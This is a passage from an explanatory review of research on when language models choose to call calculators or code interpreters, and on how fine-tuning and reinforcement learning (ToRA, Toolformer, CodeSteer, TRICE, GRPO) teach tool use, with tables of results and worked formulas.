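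The weaker models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini switched to code as soon as the questions became slightly complex, and scored 100% at every length. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was overconfident in its text reasoning. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a difference in how OpenAI trained the three models to use the tool. On the puzzle Game 24, GPT-4o was even slower to switch, and began to write code only when the puzzles became extremely large.

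*R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a similar reliance on text in a later model, GPT-5. The model first answers a question wrongly in words. When told to use code, it writes a program that produces the right answer, but it ignores the output and answers from its own reasoning. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The length of a number is also an imperfect guide to whether a model will miscalculate. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested GPT-5.2 without tools and told it to give only the answer. Sato measured the model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied all 15,876 pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 126, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. It also wrongly answered that the string 11000 contains an odd number of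 1s.

127 × 82 looks no harder than the multiplications around it. A model that decides whether to run code by how a question looks will miss isolated errors like this one, unless it also runs code for many questions it would have answered correctly.

### Defining need separately for each model

Researchers have to establish whether a model needed a tool before they can say that it misjudged its need. Many earlier studies gave each question one label for all models, although a large model may easily do a sum that a small one gets wrong. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) label the questions separately for each model. They put each question to the model ten times without a tool, with some randomness in how it generates text, and count the model as needing the tool unless all ten answers are right.

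They applied this test to 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from 21 + 59 to products of three-digit numbers and chains of up to 39 small terms. They then offered four small open-weight models a calculator and recorded whether each model called it. A calculator is simpler to use than a code interpreter because the model only has to write an expression, but the decision to call either one is much the same. The table gives percentages of all problems.

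| Model | Needed and called | Needed, not called (underuse) | Not needed, but called (overuse) | Not needed, not called | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0 | 3.5 | 38.2 | 47.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 67.1 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5 | 30.1 | 8.4 | 51.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 32.9 | 54.0 |

Qwen3-8B mostly called code when it wasn't needed, while both Llama models mostly failed to call it when it was. These patterns don't carry over to other tasks. On 817 factual questions with a search tool, Qwen3-8B underused the tool more than it overused it, and Qwen3-4B did the opposite.

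Whether a model needed the calculator only weakly influenced whether it called it. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 76% of the problems where it needed help and on 45% of the others, but Llama-3.2-3B called it less often when it needed help (25%) than when it didn't (31%). Three of the four models would have had less mismatch if they had never called the calculator. Qwen3-8B, for example, needed it on only 14.5% of the problems, so never calling it would have cut the model's mismatch from 41.7% to 14.5%.

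Never calling a tool would still be a bad policy, because a missed call can produce a wrong answer, while a needless call to a calculator wastes only a little time. The mismatch rate counts both errors equally. Qwen3-8B has a higher mismatch rate than Llama-3.1-8B, but its errors are probably less harmful.

### How strict is the ten-run test?

Some of the underuse is milder than the label suggests. If a model is right with probability p on each run, the chance that it fails at least once in ten runs is

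1 − p¹⁰.

The test classifies a model that is right 95% of the time as needing the tool in about 40% of cases. If the model then answers in text, the test counts this as underuse, although the answer will probably be right. At 99% accuracy per run, the share classified as needing the tool is still almost 10%. With enough runs, the test would classify a model as needing the tool on any question it doesn't always answer correctly.

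Cheng and colleagues checked how the number of runs affects which problems count as needing the tool. Averaged over the four models, 26.2% of arithmetic problems did with five runs, 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen. Nearly a fifth of the "needs the tool" labels in the main test therefore depend on using ten runs instead of five. The researchers also turned randomness off when they recorded whether the models chose to call the tool. A model that fails one random run in ten may well answer correctly with randomness off.

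The strict definition doesn't account for all the underuse. With only five runs, Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator on 46.7% of all problems but called it on only 28% of all problems. Even if every call had gone to a problem where it needed help, it would have needed the calculator but not called it on more than 18% of all problems. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives at least 15%.

### Recognising a need without acting on it

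A model might fail to call a tool because its hidden states don't encode that the problem is too hard, or because they do but this information doesn't lead to a tool call. To tell these cases apart, Cheng and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. A hidden state is the list of values that one layer of the network computes for one token.

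1. The researchers run the model on each question and save the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token, before the model starts to answer.

2. They train a probe on 70% of the questions. It multiplies each value in h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability, σ(w · h + b). Training adjusts the weights w so that this probability predicts whether the model needs the tool.

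3. They test the probe on the remaining 30%. If it predicts need well, the hidden state contains information about need in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

4. They train a second probe in the same way to predict whether the model will actually call the tool.

On arithmetic, both probes worked moderately well or better for most models, across a wide range of layers. The researchers then compared the two sets of weights. Each set is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If information about need drove the decision to call, the two directions should be similar. They partly agreed in the middle layers of some models, but they were nearly at right angles in the last layers at the last token of the question, which determine how the model's answer begins. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B,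 the cosine there was −0.018.

For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the model needed the tool on each problem, whether the probe detected that need, and whether the model called the tool. In most of the mismatches, the probe was right and the model did the opposite of what the probe indicated. This was true even where the probe was almost certain, so the mismatches were not mainly borderline cases.

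When the researchers used the probe to control whether the model called the tool, the mismatch on unseen arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Cheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, which may claim too much. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it to judge its own ability. Arithmetic is harder with long expressions and large numbers, and any model that has read the question has information about both, so the probe may only be detecting the length of the problem. It did worse on factual questions, where the difficulty is hard to tell from the wording. The tracing method is also biased towards the conclusion, because it treats the probe's output as what the model recognises. As the probe improves, the researchers will attribute more of the mismatch to the step from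 recognising to acting.

Cheng and colleagues asked each model whether it needed a tool, yes or no, and then let it answer the question. On arithmetic, the replies were only weakly related to actual need and were much less accurate than the probes. The models still mostly acted in line with their replies. Qwen3-8B contradicted its own reply on only 2% of the problems, and being asked changed whether it called the tool on almost half of them. The models' hidden states therefore contain useful information about need that doesn't reach their replies or actions.

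### A second set of models, and the effect of prompts

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in six open-weight models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has easy, medium and hard versions of tasks that involve calculation, factual knowledge, or following a procedure such as a computer program. A task counts as needing a tool if the model fails it without one.

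The probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs the tool than to a random task that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes also scored at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so they weren't only separating easy tasks from hard ones, although they may have relied partly on the type of task.

With no instruction about when to use tools, these models tended to call them too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) also studied needless calls, testing models with a Python interpreter on mathematics. Both probe studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. It called a tool on fewer than one in five arithmetic problems in the study by Cheng and colleagues, but averaged roughly one call or more per task in the study by Sun and colleagues, as did every other model tested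 there. The tools, tasks and prompts differed, so a model's call rate in one test is a poor guide to its rate in another.

When Sun and colleagues described tools as expensive and told models to use them sparingly, the models cut calls they needed as well as unnecessary ones. For Qwen3-4B, each call avoided on hard tasks reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much as each call avoided on easy tasks. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing.

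Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped somewhat on easy tasks, but it failed with the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described tool calls instead of producing valid ones. Sun and colleagues had more success using the probe to choose the response's first sentence, which said either that the model could solve the problem directly or that it needed a tool. This removed 38% of tool calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

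Small changes in wording can decide whether a model calls a tool at all, even if a human reader would see almost no difference in meaning. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a study of a training method, gave models arithmetic problems and a calculator. The original prompt said that solving directly was preferred and that the calculator was for cases where "direct calculation risks an error". A Gemma 3 model given that prompt never used the calculator. The researchers had to rewrite the line for Gemma, telling it to solve a problem directly if it could get the exact answer by hand and to use the calculator otherwise.

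### Need is different from benefit

A model may need help and still gain nothing from a tool, because it uses the tool badly. Let p be the chance that the model answers correctly without the tool and q the chance with it. If a right answer is worth V and a call costs k, calling is worthwhile when

(q − p)V > k.

Need depends only on p, but benefit depends on the difference between q and p. Under this rule, a call that looks needless may still be sensible. If a model is right 95% of the time alone and always right with a calculator, a call is worth making as long as the resources it uses are worth less than a twentieth of the value of a right answer.

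Wu and colleagues, whose squaring test appeared earlier, studied this distinction by running each question without a tool, with a compulsory call, and with the choice left to the model. The table shows results for four of their seven models on multiplications of several short numbers and on GSM-Hard, the word problems with large numbers. "Helped" is the percentage of questions that the model got wrong without a tool and right with a compulsory call.

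| Task and model | Correct without tool (%) | Correct with compulsory call (%) | Helped (%) | Called when free to choose (%) | Correct when free to choose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication: GPT-5.5 | 99 | 100 | 1 | 66 | 100 |
| Multiplication: GPT-OSS-120B | 90 | 100 | 10 | 61 | 100 |
| Multiplication: Mistral Small 3.1 | 31 | 29 | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| Multiplication: Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
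| GSM-Hard: GPT-5.5 | 72 | 75 | 4 | 29 | 73 |
| GSM-Hard: GPT-OSS-120B | 66 | 64 | 4 | 31 | 65 |
| GSM-Hard: Mistral Small 3.1 | 52 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 51 |
| GSM-Hard: Llama 3.2 3B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 97 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 called the calculator on two thirds of the multiplications, although the calculator helped on only 1% of all the multiplications. Calling it often was still reasonable, because the calculator was free and the model could not predict which answers it would get wrong. On GSM-Hard, the model used the calculator less often, skipping it on many questions where it would have helped and calling it on others where it made no difference. Perfect choices would have raised the model's score only slightly, to 76%.

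Results from the smaller models show that need alone is a bad guide to whether a model should call a tool. Llama 3.2 3B badly needed help with multiplication and called the calculator every time, but it got every answer wrong. The calculator's outputs were correct, so the model must have written the wrong calls or misused the outputs. Mistral Small 3.1 failed almost half of GSM-Hard without a tool, yet called the calculator on only 5% of the questions. Judged by need, it severely underused the calculator, but requiring it to make calls cut its accuracy from 52% to 28%.

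Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers on hidden states to predict need, and let them decide when the model should call the tool. On GSM-Hard, this cut the share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B made calls from 94% to 29%, and its accuracy rose from 56% to 59%. For Mistral Small 3.1, the classifier raised the share from 5% to 43%, and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. The researchers tested classifiers for benefit on web search. These were less reliable than the classifiers for need, because benefit depends on what the tool will return and what the model will do with it.

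Models do better when the need is obvious. In the squaring test, GPT-5.5 called the calculator every time and GPT-OSS-120B called it 97% of the time. Similarly, in *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in realistic product settings, models that could run code mostly skipped it on tasks that took few steps and used it consistently on the most demanding ones. That code mainly combined many calls to other tools into one script, so this is only indirect evidence about exact computation.

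### What chat products do by default

Little public evidence shows what chat products do when a user simply asks them to count letters or multiply two numbers. Researchers ran most of the tests described here through programming interfaces, with prompts and tools they chose themselves. A chat product adds its own instructions, and the company can change those or the model at any time. One line in a prompt can stop a model from calling a calculator, so these results may not carry over to chat products.

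Sato tested one product directly in January 2026, using the web interface to ask GPT-5.2, in its thinking mode, whether a string of eleven brackets was balanced, meaning that every opening bracket had a matching closing one. No string with an odd number of brackets can be balanced, but the model often said that this one was. ChatGPT can run code, and a short program would have settled the question, so the model probably did not run one. OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

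GPT-5.5's results suggest that newer models use a tool more readily for multiplication, at least when a calculator is the only tool available. It is less clear whether they also run code to count the letters in a word, but for ordinary words this now rarely matters. For a long string or a large multiplication, the user can ask for code. The models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2024 always followed that instruction, and for multiplication a program nearly always gives the right result. The GPT-5 example is a reason to also compare the model's answer with the program's output, if the application displays it.

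## How are models taught from examples to write and run code?

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example trajectories, which are records of reasoning, running a program, reading the output and continuing from there. Few such records exist, although worked solutions and programs are both plentiful, so researchers have a stronger model (the teacher) produce them for the model being trained (the student).

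### Collecting solutions from a teacher

*ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of the procedure that most later work follows. It used GPT-4 as the teacher model and Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama as the student models.

1. The researchers took questions with known answers from two training sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

2. GPT-4 attempted each question with a code interpreter, in at most three rounds of reasoning and code.

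3. The researchers kept an attempt if its final answer was correct and its tool calls had worked.

4. Where GPT-4 failed, it tried ten more times with some randomness, and the researchers kept up to four correct attempts.

This produced 16,000 trajectories. GPT-4 eventually solved 98.2% of the GSM8K questions but 83.1% of the MATH questions. Since an unsolved question leaves no example, the hardest questions were the least represented in the student models' training data.

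To add variety, Gou and colleagues had the trained students attempt each question 64 times and kept the correct attempts. Wrong solutions often start well, so they also cut these off partway and had a 34-billion-parameter model finish them. The extra examples raised the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama student's score on MATH from 40.2% to 44.6%.

The students still made little use of the loop. They averaged 1.02 tool calls per problem, so they nearly always wrote one program and then answered. In a separate comparison on MATH with equal amounts of training data, most of the gain from mixing text and code came from using code at all. Llama 2 did 29.0 points better with the mix than with text alone, but only 6.7 points better than with programs alone.

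Discarding attempts with wrong answers improves the trained model. Chen and colleagues built 6,500 training examples for R1-Code-Interpreter, and when they added an equal number of attempts with wrong answers, the resulting model was worse and less stable.

### What a correct answer doesn't show

A trajectory can pass the answer filter with a bad program. If the question is how many r's are in "strawberry", `print(3)` passes, even though it states the answer without computing it. A program that counts only lower-case r's also passes, although it would miss the first r in "Raspberry".

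How many bad trajectories get through depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Let s be the share of attempts with a sound method, and assume that these always succeed. If an unsound attempt is right with probability g, the unsound share of the trajectories that pass is

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

If s is 60% and the question is yes-or-no (g = 50%), a quarter of the surviving trajectories are unsound. If a guess succeeds only 1% of the time, fewer than 1% are unsound. The filter is therefore much safer for problems like multiplying long numbers than for questions such as whether a string of brackets is balanced.

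Some researchers add further checks. *WebWatcher* (2025), which trains a web research agent, uses GPT-4o to review every step for contradictions and unjustified tool calls, and drops trajectories with fewer than three tool calls. In *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning* (2025), the code must finish within ten seconds, have at least six lines besides comments, and use every input it declares. The input test can catch programs that ignore the question's data. But the minimum numbers of tool calls and lines would suit exact computation poorly, because the best program there is often one line, run in one call.

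Another option is to rewrite trajectories that have the right answer but poor reasoning. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) prompts a model to look for redundant steps, unclear logic and vague wording, then write a new solution from scratch. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite examples so that they checked results and backed out of failed approaches more often. After fine-tuning, average scores on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.9% to 36.8% for one Qwen2.5 model and from 33.1% to 35.2% for another. The score fell from 52.1% to 45.1% for Qwen3-8B, which already had extensive training in reasoning, apparently because examples that look better to a reader can still disrupt habits that already work.

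### Testing whether a call helped

None of these filters directly tests whether the tool contributed to the answer. An earlier paper, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), did test this, without an answer key. It had a language model called GPT-J suggest tool calls to insert into web text, and kept a call only if its result helped GPT-J predict the following words.

The measure is a weighted loss. For a call at position i in a text with tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, it is

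L(z) = −Σ w_(j−i) log P(x_j | z, x₁ … x_(j−1)), summed over j ≥ i,

where z is whatever the researchers put in front of the text. The weights w fall to zero after five tokens, so a result has to help almost immediately. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call or with a call but no result, whichever is lower. The method keeps the call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold. Including the call without its result in the comparison matters because the call alone may give away what comes next. "735 / 499", for example, already suggests that a ratio will follow.

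In one text, Venus is "1.47 (735 / 499) times hotter" than it should be. A calculator call inserted just before the number returns 1.47 and scores 1.59. In a medical text about "85 patients (23%)", the model generated a call to divide 85 by 23, which is meaningless. It scored −0.02, so the filter removed it. But the filter can keep a useless call. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", prompted by an advertising slogan, returned an article about a song and still scored 0.92.

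The method found few examples of arithmetic, because web text seldom states a calculation and its result together. At a threshold of 0.5, it kept 3,680 calculator examples, compared with 207,241 for Wikipedia search. Toolformer still solved 44.0% of the problems in MAWPS, a set of simple word problems, compared with 9.9% for plain GPT-J. It used the calculator on 97.9% of problems across three such sets, but this is weak evidence that it had learned when to call, because the researchers had set the software to start a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens.

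Toolformer also couldn't learn to use the result of one call in a later one, because its method chose each call independently. Trajectories like those in ToRA can include calls that use earlier results.

*OpenVisTool* (2026) combines the two approaches for tasks involving images. Its filter first requires a correct answer, then gives a model the trajectory's tool calls and results, without the teacher's reasoning or answer. It compares the model's accuracy over four attempts with its accuracy without the tools. For exact computation, such a test would reward a program that computes the answer, but it could also reward `print(3)`, because the output contains the answer.

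### Learning only from what the model wrote

Once the researchers have their trajectories, they train the student to predict each one token by token. They usually leave the interpreter's output out of the loss, which is called output masking. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues write the masked loss for one trajectory as

L = −(1 / Σδ_j) Σ δ_j log P(x_j | x₁ … x_(j−1)).

P is the probability that the student assigns to token x_j given all the tokens before it. The mask δ_j is 1 for the example's reasoning, code and answer, and 0 for the question and the interpreter's output. Training lowers L by making the tokens with a mask of 1 more likely. The interpreter's output is still part of the student's input, so the student learns to continue from it without learning to generate it.

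Suppose an example has 20 tokens of text and code, each predicted with probability 0.9, and one token of interpreter output, predicted with probability 0.1. Without the mask, the output token would account for 52% of the total loss. Much of the training would then go toward predicting a digit that the interpreter supplies.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that a model trained on tool output learns to invent results instead of calling the tool. The loss keeps falling while this happens, so a developer who watches only the loss won't notice. *AgentMath* (2025) masks the output to keep the model from memorising it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents masking as a standard detail of training for tool use.

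Learning to predict results may help a model somewhat when it has to work without tools. Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer with the ordinary loss on text that included calls and results. With its tools switched off, it scored 14.8% on ASDiv, another set of word problems, compared with 7.5% for the original GPT-J. They suspect that the many worked calls improved its own arithmetic. With tools, it scored 40.4%, a much larger gain.

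A mask can also exclude mistakes from the loss. *FaithEyes* (2026), which trains models to process images with code, includes trajectories with a wrong first call and a correct second one. It computes the loss only on the second call, so that the model learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

### CodeSteer: a small model that advises a larger one

The methods above all train the model that solves the problem. In CodeSteer, Chen and colleagues instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to advise GPT-4o, which they left unchanged.

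1. The adviser reads the question and tells GPT-4o to use either code or text.

2. GPT-4o gives a complete answer.

3. Two checks follow. A fixed script looks for loops, searches and other signs of real computation in the code, which helps to expose text-like code. GPT-4o also writes and runs a separate program to verify its answer.

4. The adviser reads the results and either accepts the answer or gives new advice, such as switching from text to code.

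Chen and colleagues made training examples by having GPT-4o act as both the adviser and the model being advised, with extra hints in the adviser's prompt. They kept the attempts that ended in a correct answer, about 12,000 from 28 of SymBench's 37 tasks, and held back the other nine tasks for testing.

Keeping every correct attempt creates a problem with the first move. On the same question, one attempt may go straight to code and succeed, while another tries text, fails, and then succeeds with code. Both pass the filter. If p is the adviser's probability of starting with code, and the two kinds of attempt are equally common, the average loss on the first move is

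−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = ½. One example pushes the adviser towards code and the other equally towards text, so it never learns that code was the better start.

Chen and colleagues responded by doubling the weight of the last two rounds in each trajectory. The direct attempt has only two rounds, "code" and "accept", so its first move gets double weight. The longer attempt has three, so its opening "text" keeps a weight of one. The loss is now lowest at p = ⅔. Without the doubling, the adviser's average score was 5.3 points lower on the nine unseen tasks, but only 1.5 points lower over all 37 tasks.

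The second stage of training uses direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of responses, in this case pieces of advice, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. To find pairs, the researchers had the adviser try two or three pieces of advice at the same point and followed each to its end. An attempt that ends in round i scores 15 − i if the answer is correct and −i if it is wrong. Advice that leads to further rounds gets the average score of its continuations.

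Suppose that the adviser can start with code or text:

- After "use code", one continuation ends correctly in round 2 and scores 15 − 2 = 13. The other ends wrongly in round 2 and scores −2. The advice scores (13 − 2) / 2 = 5.5.
- After "use text", one continuation ends wrongly in round 2 and scores −2. The other goes on to round 3, where one branch is correct (12) and one is wrong (−3), for an average of 4.5. The advice scores (−2 + 4.5) / 2 = 1.25.

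The scores differ by 4.25. Chen and colleagues used pairs that differed by more than 2, so this pair would teach the adviser to prefer code. They also required at least one positive score in each pair. Otherwise, a wrong answer in round 2 (−2) would be preferred to one in round 5 (−5), and the adviser could learn to give up early. This stage used 5,500 pairs.

The table gives average scores on the scale used earlier for o1 and R1, where 100 would mean matching the best method on every task.

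| Method, all with GPT-4o | All 37 tasks | 28 training tasks | 9 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53.3 | 59.3 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o as its own adviser, with hints | 74.8 | 77.0 | 67.9 |
| Small model chooses code or text once | 77.9 | 79.7 | 72.1 |
| CodeSteer, first training stage only | 79.1 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| CodeSteer, both stages | 86.4 | 88.1 | 81.3 |

CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's score from 53.3 to 86.4, but nearly two thirds of that gain did not require training an adviser. GPT-4o reached 74.8 when it advised itself with the same two checks and some hints. Training an adviser added another 11.6 points, mostly from the preference stage.

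On the nine unseen tasks, the score rose from 34.5 to 81.3. For some of these tasks, such as letter counting and multiplication, an instruction to write code is enough. But the adviser did more than repeat that instruction, since always using code scored 63.2. The unseen tasks are symbolic puzzles much like the training tasks, so the result doesn't show how the adviser would handle ordinary requests.

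The adviser also worked with models it hadn't trained with. On five tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose from 29.1 to 92.0 and GPT-3.5's from 8.6 to 42.3. Chen and colleagues had picked tasks on which CodeSteer clearly affected GPT-4o's results, so these gains are probably larger than they would be on other tasks. Even on the chosen tasks, the advice sometimes lowered scores. Mistral Large fell from 60% to 41% on a chess puzzle about placing eight queens.

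### Inserting a calculator where a solution goes wrong

CodeSteer's examples show a choice of method for a whole answer. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) built examples that show a tool call at the step where a model had miscalculated. They worked on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For instance, a player given 99, 11, 46 and 48 can reach a target of 44 with (99 − 11) / (48 − 46).

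Their method starts from existing written solutions and a model already trained on them.

1. A program checks the arithmetic in each solution. If it finds an error, such as 99 − 11 = 87, it keeps the reasoning up to that step and corrects the value.

2. If the arithmetic is right but the final answer is wrong, the program keeps all the reasoning and adds a calculator check that exposes the failure.

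3. The trained model writes several continuations from that point. The method picks the shortest one with a correct answer, or takes an answer from an exact solver if they all fail.

4. The program joins the pieces, with a calculator call and its result between the old reasoning and the new.

5. If the original solution was already correct, the program adds a calculator call that confirms the answer.

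On 1,024 new puzzles, the model fine-tuned on ordinary solutions was right 26.4% of the time on a single attempt. After fine-tuning on the new examples, with a working calculator, it was right 35.8% of the time. The calculator may not account for the whole improvement, because the new examples also replaced wrong solutions with correct ones.

Accuracy stayed low because many errors were not arithmetic errors. Before the calculator training, Xu and Wang found that planning errors, in which the model fails to find a combination that reaches the target, were much more common with four numbers than with three. A calculator can show that an expression misses the target, but the model has to find a better one. The confirming calls in step 5 may also have a drawback, since they teach the model to call the calculator when its answer is already right.

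### A recipe for models that already reason well

Training on examples of tool use can damage the strong reasoning skills of current reasoning models. This was less of a concern for the student models in ToRA, which had little reasoning skill to lose. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, the study behind the TRICE models, addresses this problem. Cheng and colleagues began by comparing two open-weight teacher models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax's MiniMax-M2.7. With code, both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, and their scores were within about a point of each other on two harder benchmarks.

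Cheng and colleagues trained two copies of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each on 16,000 trajectories from a different teacher. One teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote short snippets, averaging 137 tokens, that reused variables from earlier calls. The other, MiniMax-M2.7, wrote longer programs, averaging 325 tokens, that often repeated earlier definitions, and it used no code on a third of the problems. The student of GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate, and it made 29.3 calls and wrote 37,200 tokens per answer, compared with 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens for the other student. A small model can probably write short snippets more reliably than long programs, so a teacher's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it.

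The researchers then changed the examples in stages. First, they selected questions that the teacher answered correctly much more often with code than without it. Like Toolformer, this step keeps cases where the tool measurably helps, but it selects whole questions. Next, they added solutions written only in text. Finally, they removed trajectories longer than 16,000 tokens. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the share of text-only answers that ran out of tokens, and a dash means that no result was reported for that combination.

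| Training examples | HMMT 2025, with code | BeyondAIME, with code | BeyondAIME, text only | Text answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.3 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 0 |
| Code, random questions | 69.6 | 52.3 | – | – |
| Code, selected questions | 75.0 | 53.5 | 34.1 | 44 |
| Code and text | 78.3 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 19 |
| Code and text, long examples removed | 82.5 | 53.3 | – | – |

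Training only on examples with code cut the student's text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME from 54.3% to 34.1%. Without an interpreter, the model still wrote programs, then made up their output and reasoned from it. In one case it repeated almost the same line of code more than 1,500 times, until it reached the token limit. Adding text solutions to the training data raised text-only accuracy to 49.0% and barely lowered its results with code.

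Training on examples raised the student's accuracy with code by 24 points on HMMT but by only three on BeyondAIME, to 53.3%, slightly below the original model's score in text. TRICE-4B's much higher final score of 71.3% came after reinforcement learning on 4,325 difficult problems.

For the final recipe, Cheng and colleagues collected 65,000 trajectories and looked for the best point to stop fine-tuning. Early on, the 30-billion-parameter student called the tool often but became less accurate, because it had learned the format of a call before learning how to use one. One early version kept using the wrong function name, repeating the same failed cycle for more than 80 calls. With more training, accuracy recovered and rose, but the student eventually began to copy incidental features of the teacher's answers, such as their length.

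The most accurate version of the student was a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. The student was right more often on a single attempt after 16 passes through the examples than after eight, but reinforcement learning collapsed when it started from the 16-pass version, as it did from the one-pass version. So Cheng and colleagues instead chose when to stop training on the examples by how often at least one of several attempts was right and how long the answers were.

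## What does reinforcement learning add?

Reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to solve problems that it already solves some of the time. The model writes its own programs instead of imitating a teacher's, and training favours whatever led to right answers. On competition mathematics, this has raised scores by roughly 12 to 26 points over training on examples alone. On a mixture of 107 tasks, it added only about three points until researchers changed which questions the model practised on first.

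### GRPO with an interpreter in the loop

Many of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant. One round of training with a code interpreter goes as follows.

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, with some randomness so that they differ.

2. During each attempt the model can run code and read the output, as in normal use.

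3. A program compares each final answer with the known answer and gives attempt i a reward rᵢ.

4. The method compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

5. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. It masks the interpreter's output, as in fine-tuning, so only tokens that the model wrote count.

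Suppose a model makes five attempts at a long multiplication. Two are right and earn a reward of 1, and three are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.82. If the model ran code in the two right attempts and worked in text in the others, the update makes code more likely on similar questions, without anyone having to label the question as one that needs code.

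The method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a correct attempt reinforces everything the model wrote in it, including any needless calls.

To keep the model from changing too fast, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. GRPO simplifies an older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

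### R1-Code-Interpreter and the trouble with many tasks

Chen and colleagues built R1-Code-Interpreter to test whether this works beyond mathematics. They collected 144 reasoning and planning tasks: 33 from SymBench, 27 from Big-Bench-Hard and 84 from Reasoning-Gym. They randomly chose 107 for training and kept the other 37 for testing. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the 6,500 examples GPT-4o wrote, then applied GRPO with five attempts per question. Each attempt could make up to eight tool calls, and each script had 60 seconds to run.

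The reward had three terms:

- 1 point for a correct final answer
- 0.1 points if every response followed the required format, and −0.1 otherwise
- −0.1 points if the attempt took more than six turns

A correct attempt therefore earned at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.1. The reward had no term for using code or for writing code that ran.

When Chen and colleagues trained on a single task, the score rose by 27.4 points. As they added tasks, with 50 questions from each, the average gain shrank steadily, to 3.3 points with all 107 tasks. On many tasks the model scored below 10%, and often zero.

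They explain the drop by working out how much a question can teach. Suppose each attempt earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In a group of G attempts with average reward r̄, the expected squared difference between one reward and the average is

E[(rᵢ − r̄)²] = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G).

If each reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the difference between one reward and the average of its group of G has variance p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G). This is the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), plus the variance of the average, p(1 − p)/G, minus twice their covariance, which is also p(1 − p)/G. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of the update can't exceed this variance times a factor that depends on the model. The limit is highest at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.05, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, less than a fifth as much. At p = 0 or p = 1 the limit is zero, so the model learns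 nothing.

The derivation leaves out the usual division by the standard deviation. With the division, any group that contains both right and wrong answers gives a full-sized signal, so what counts is how often that happens. The chance that all G attempts agree is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

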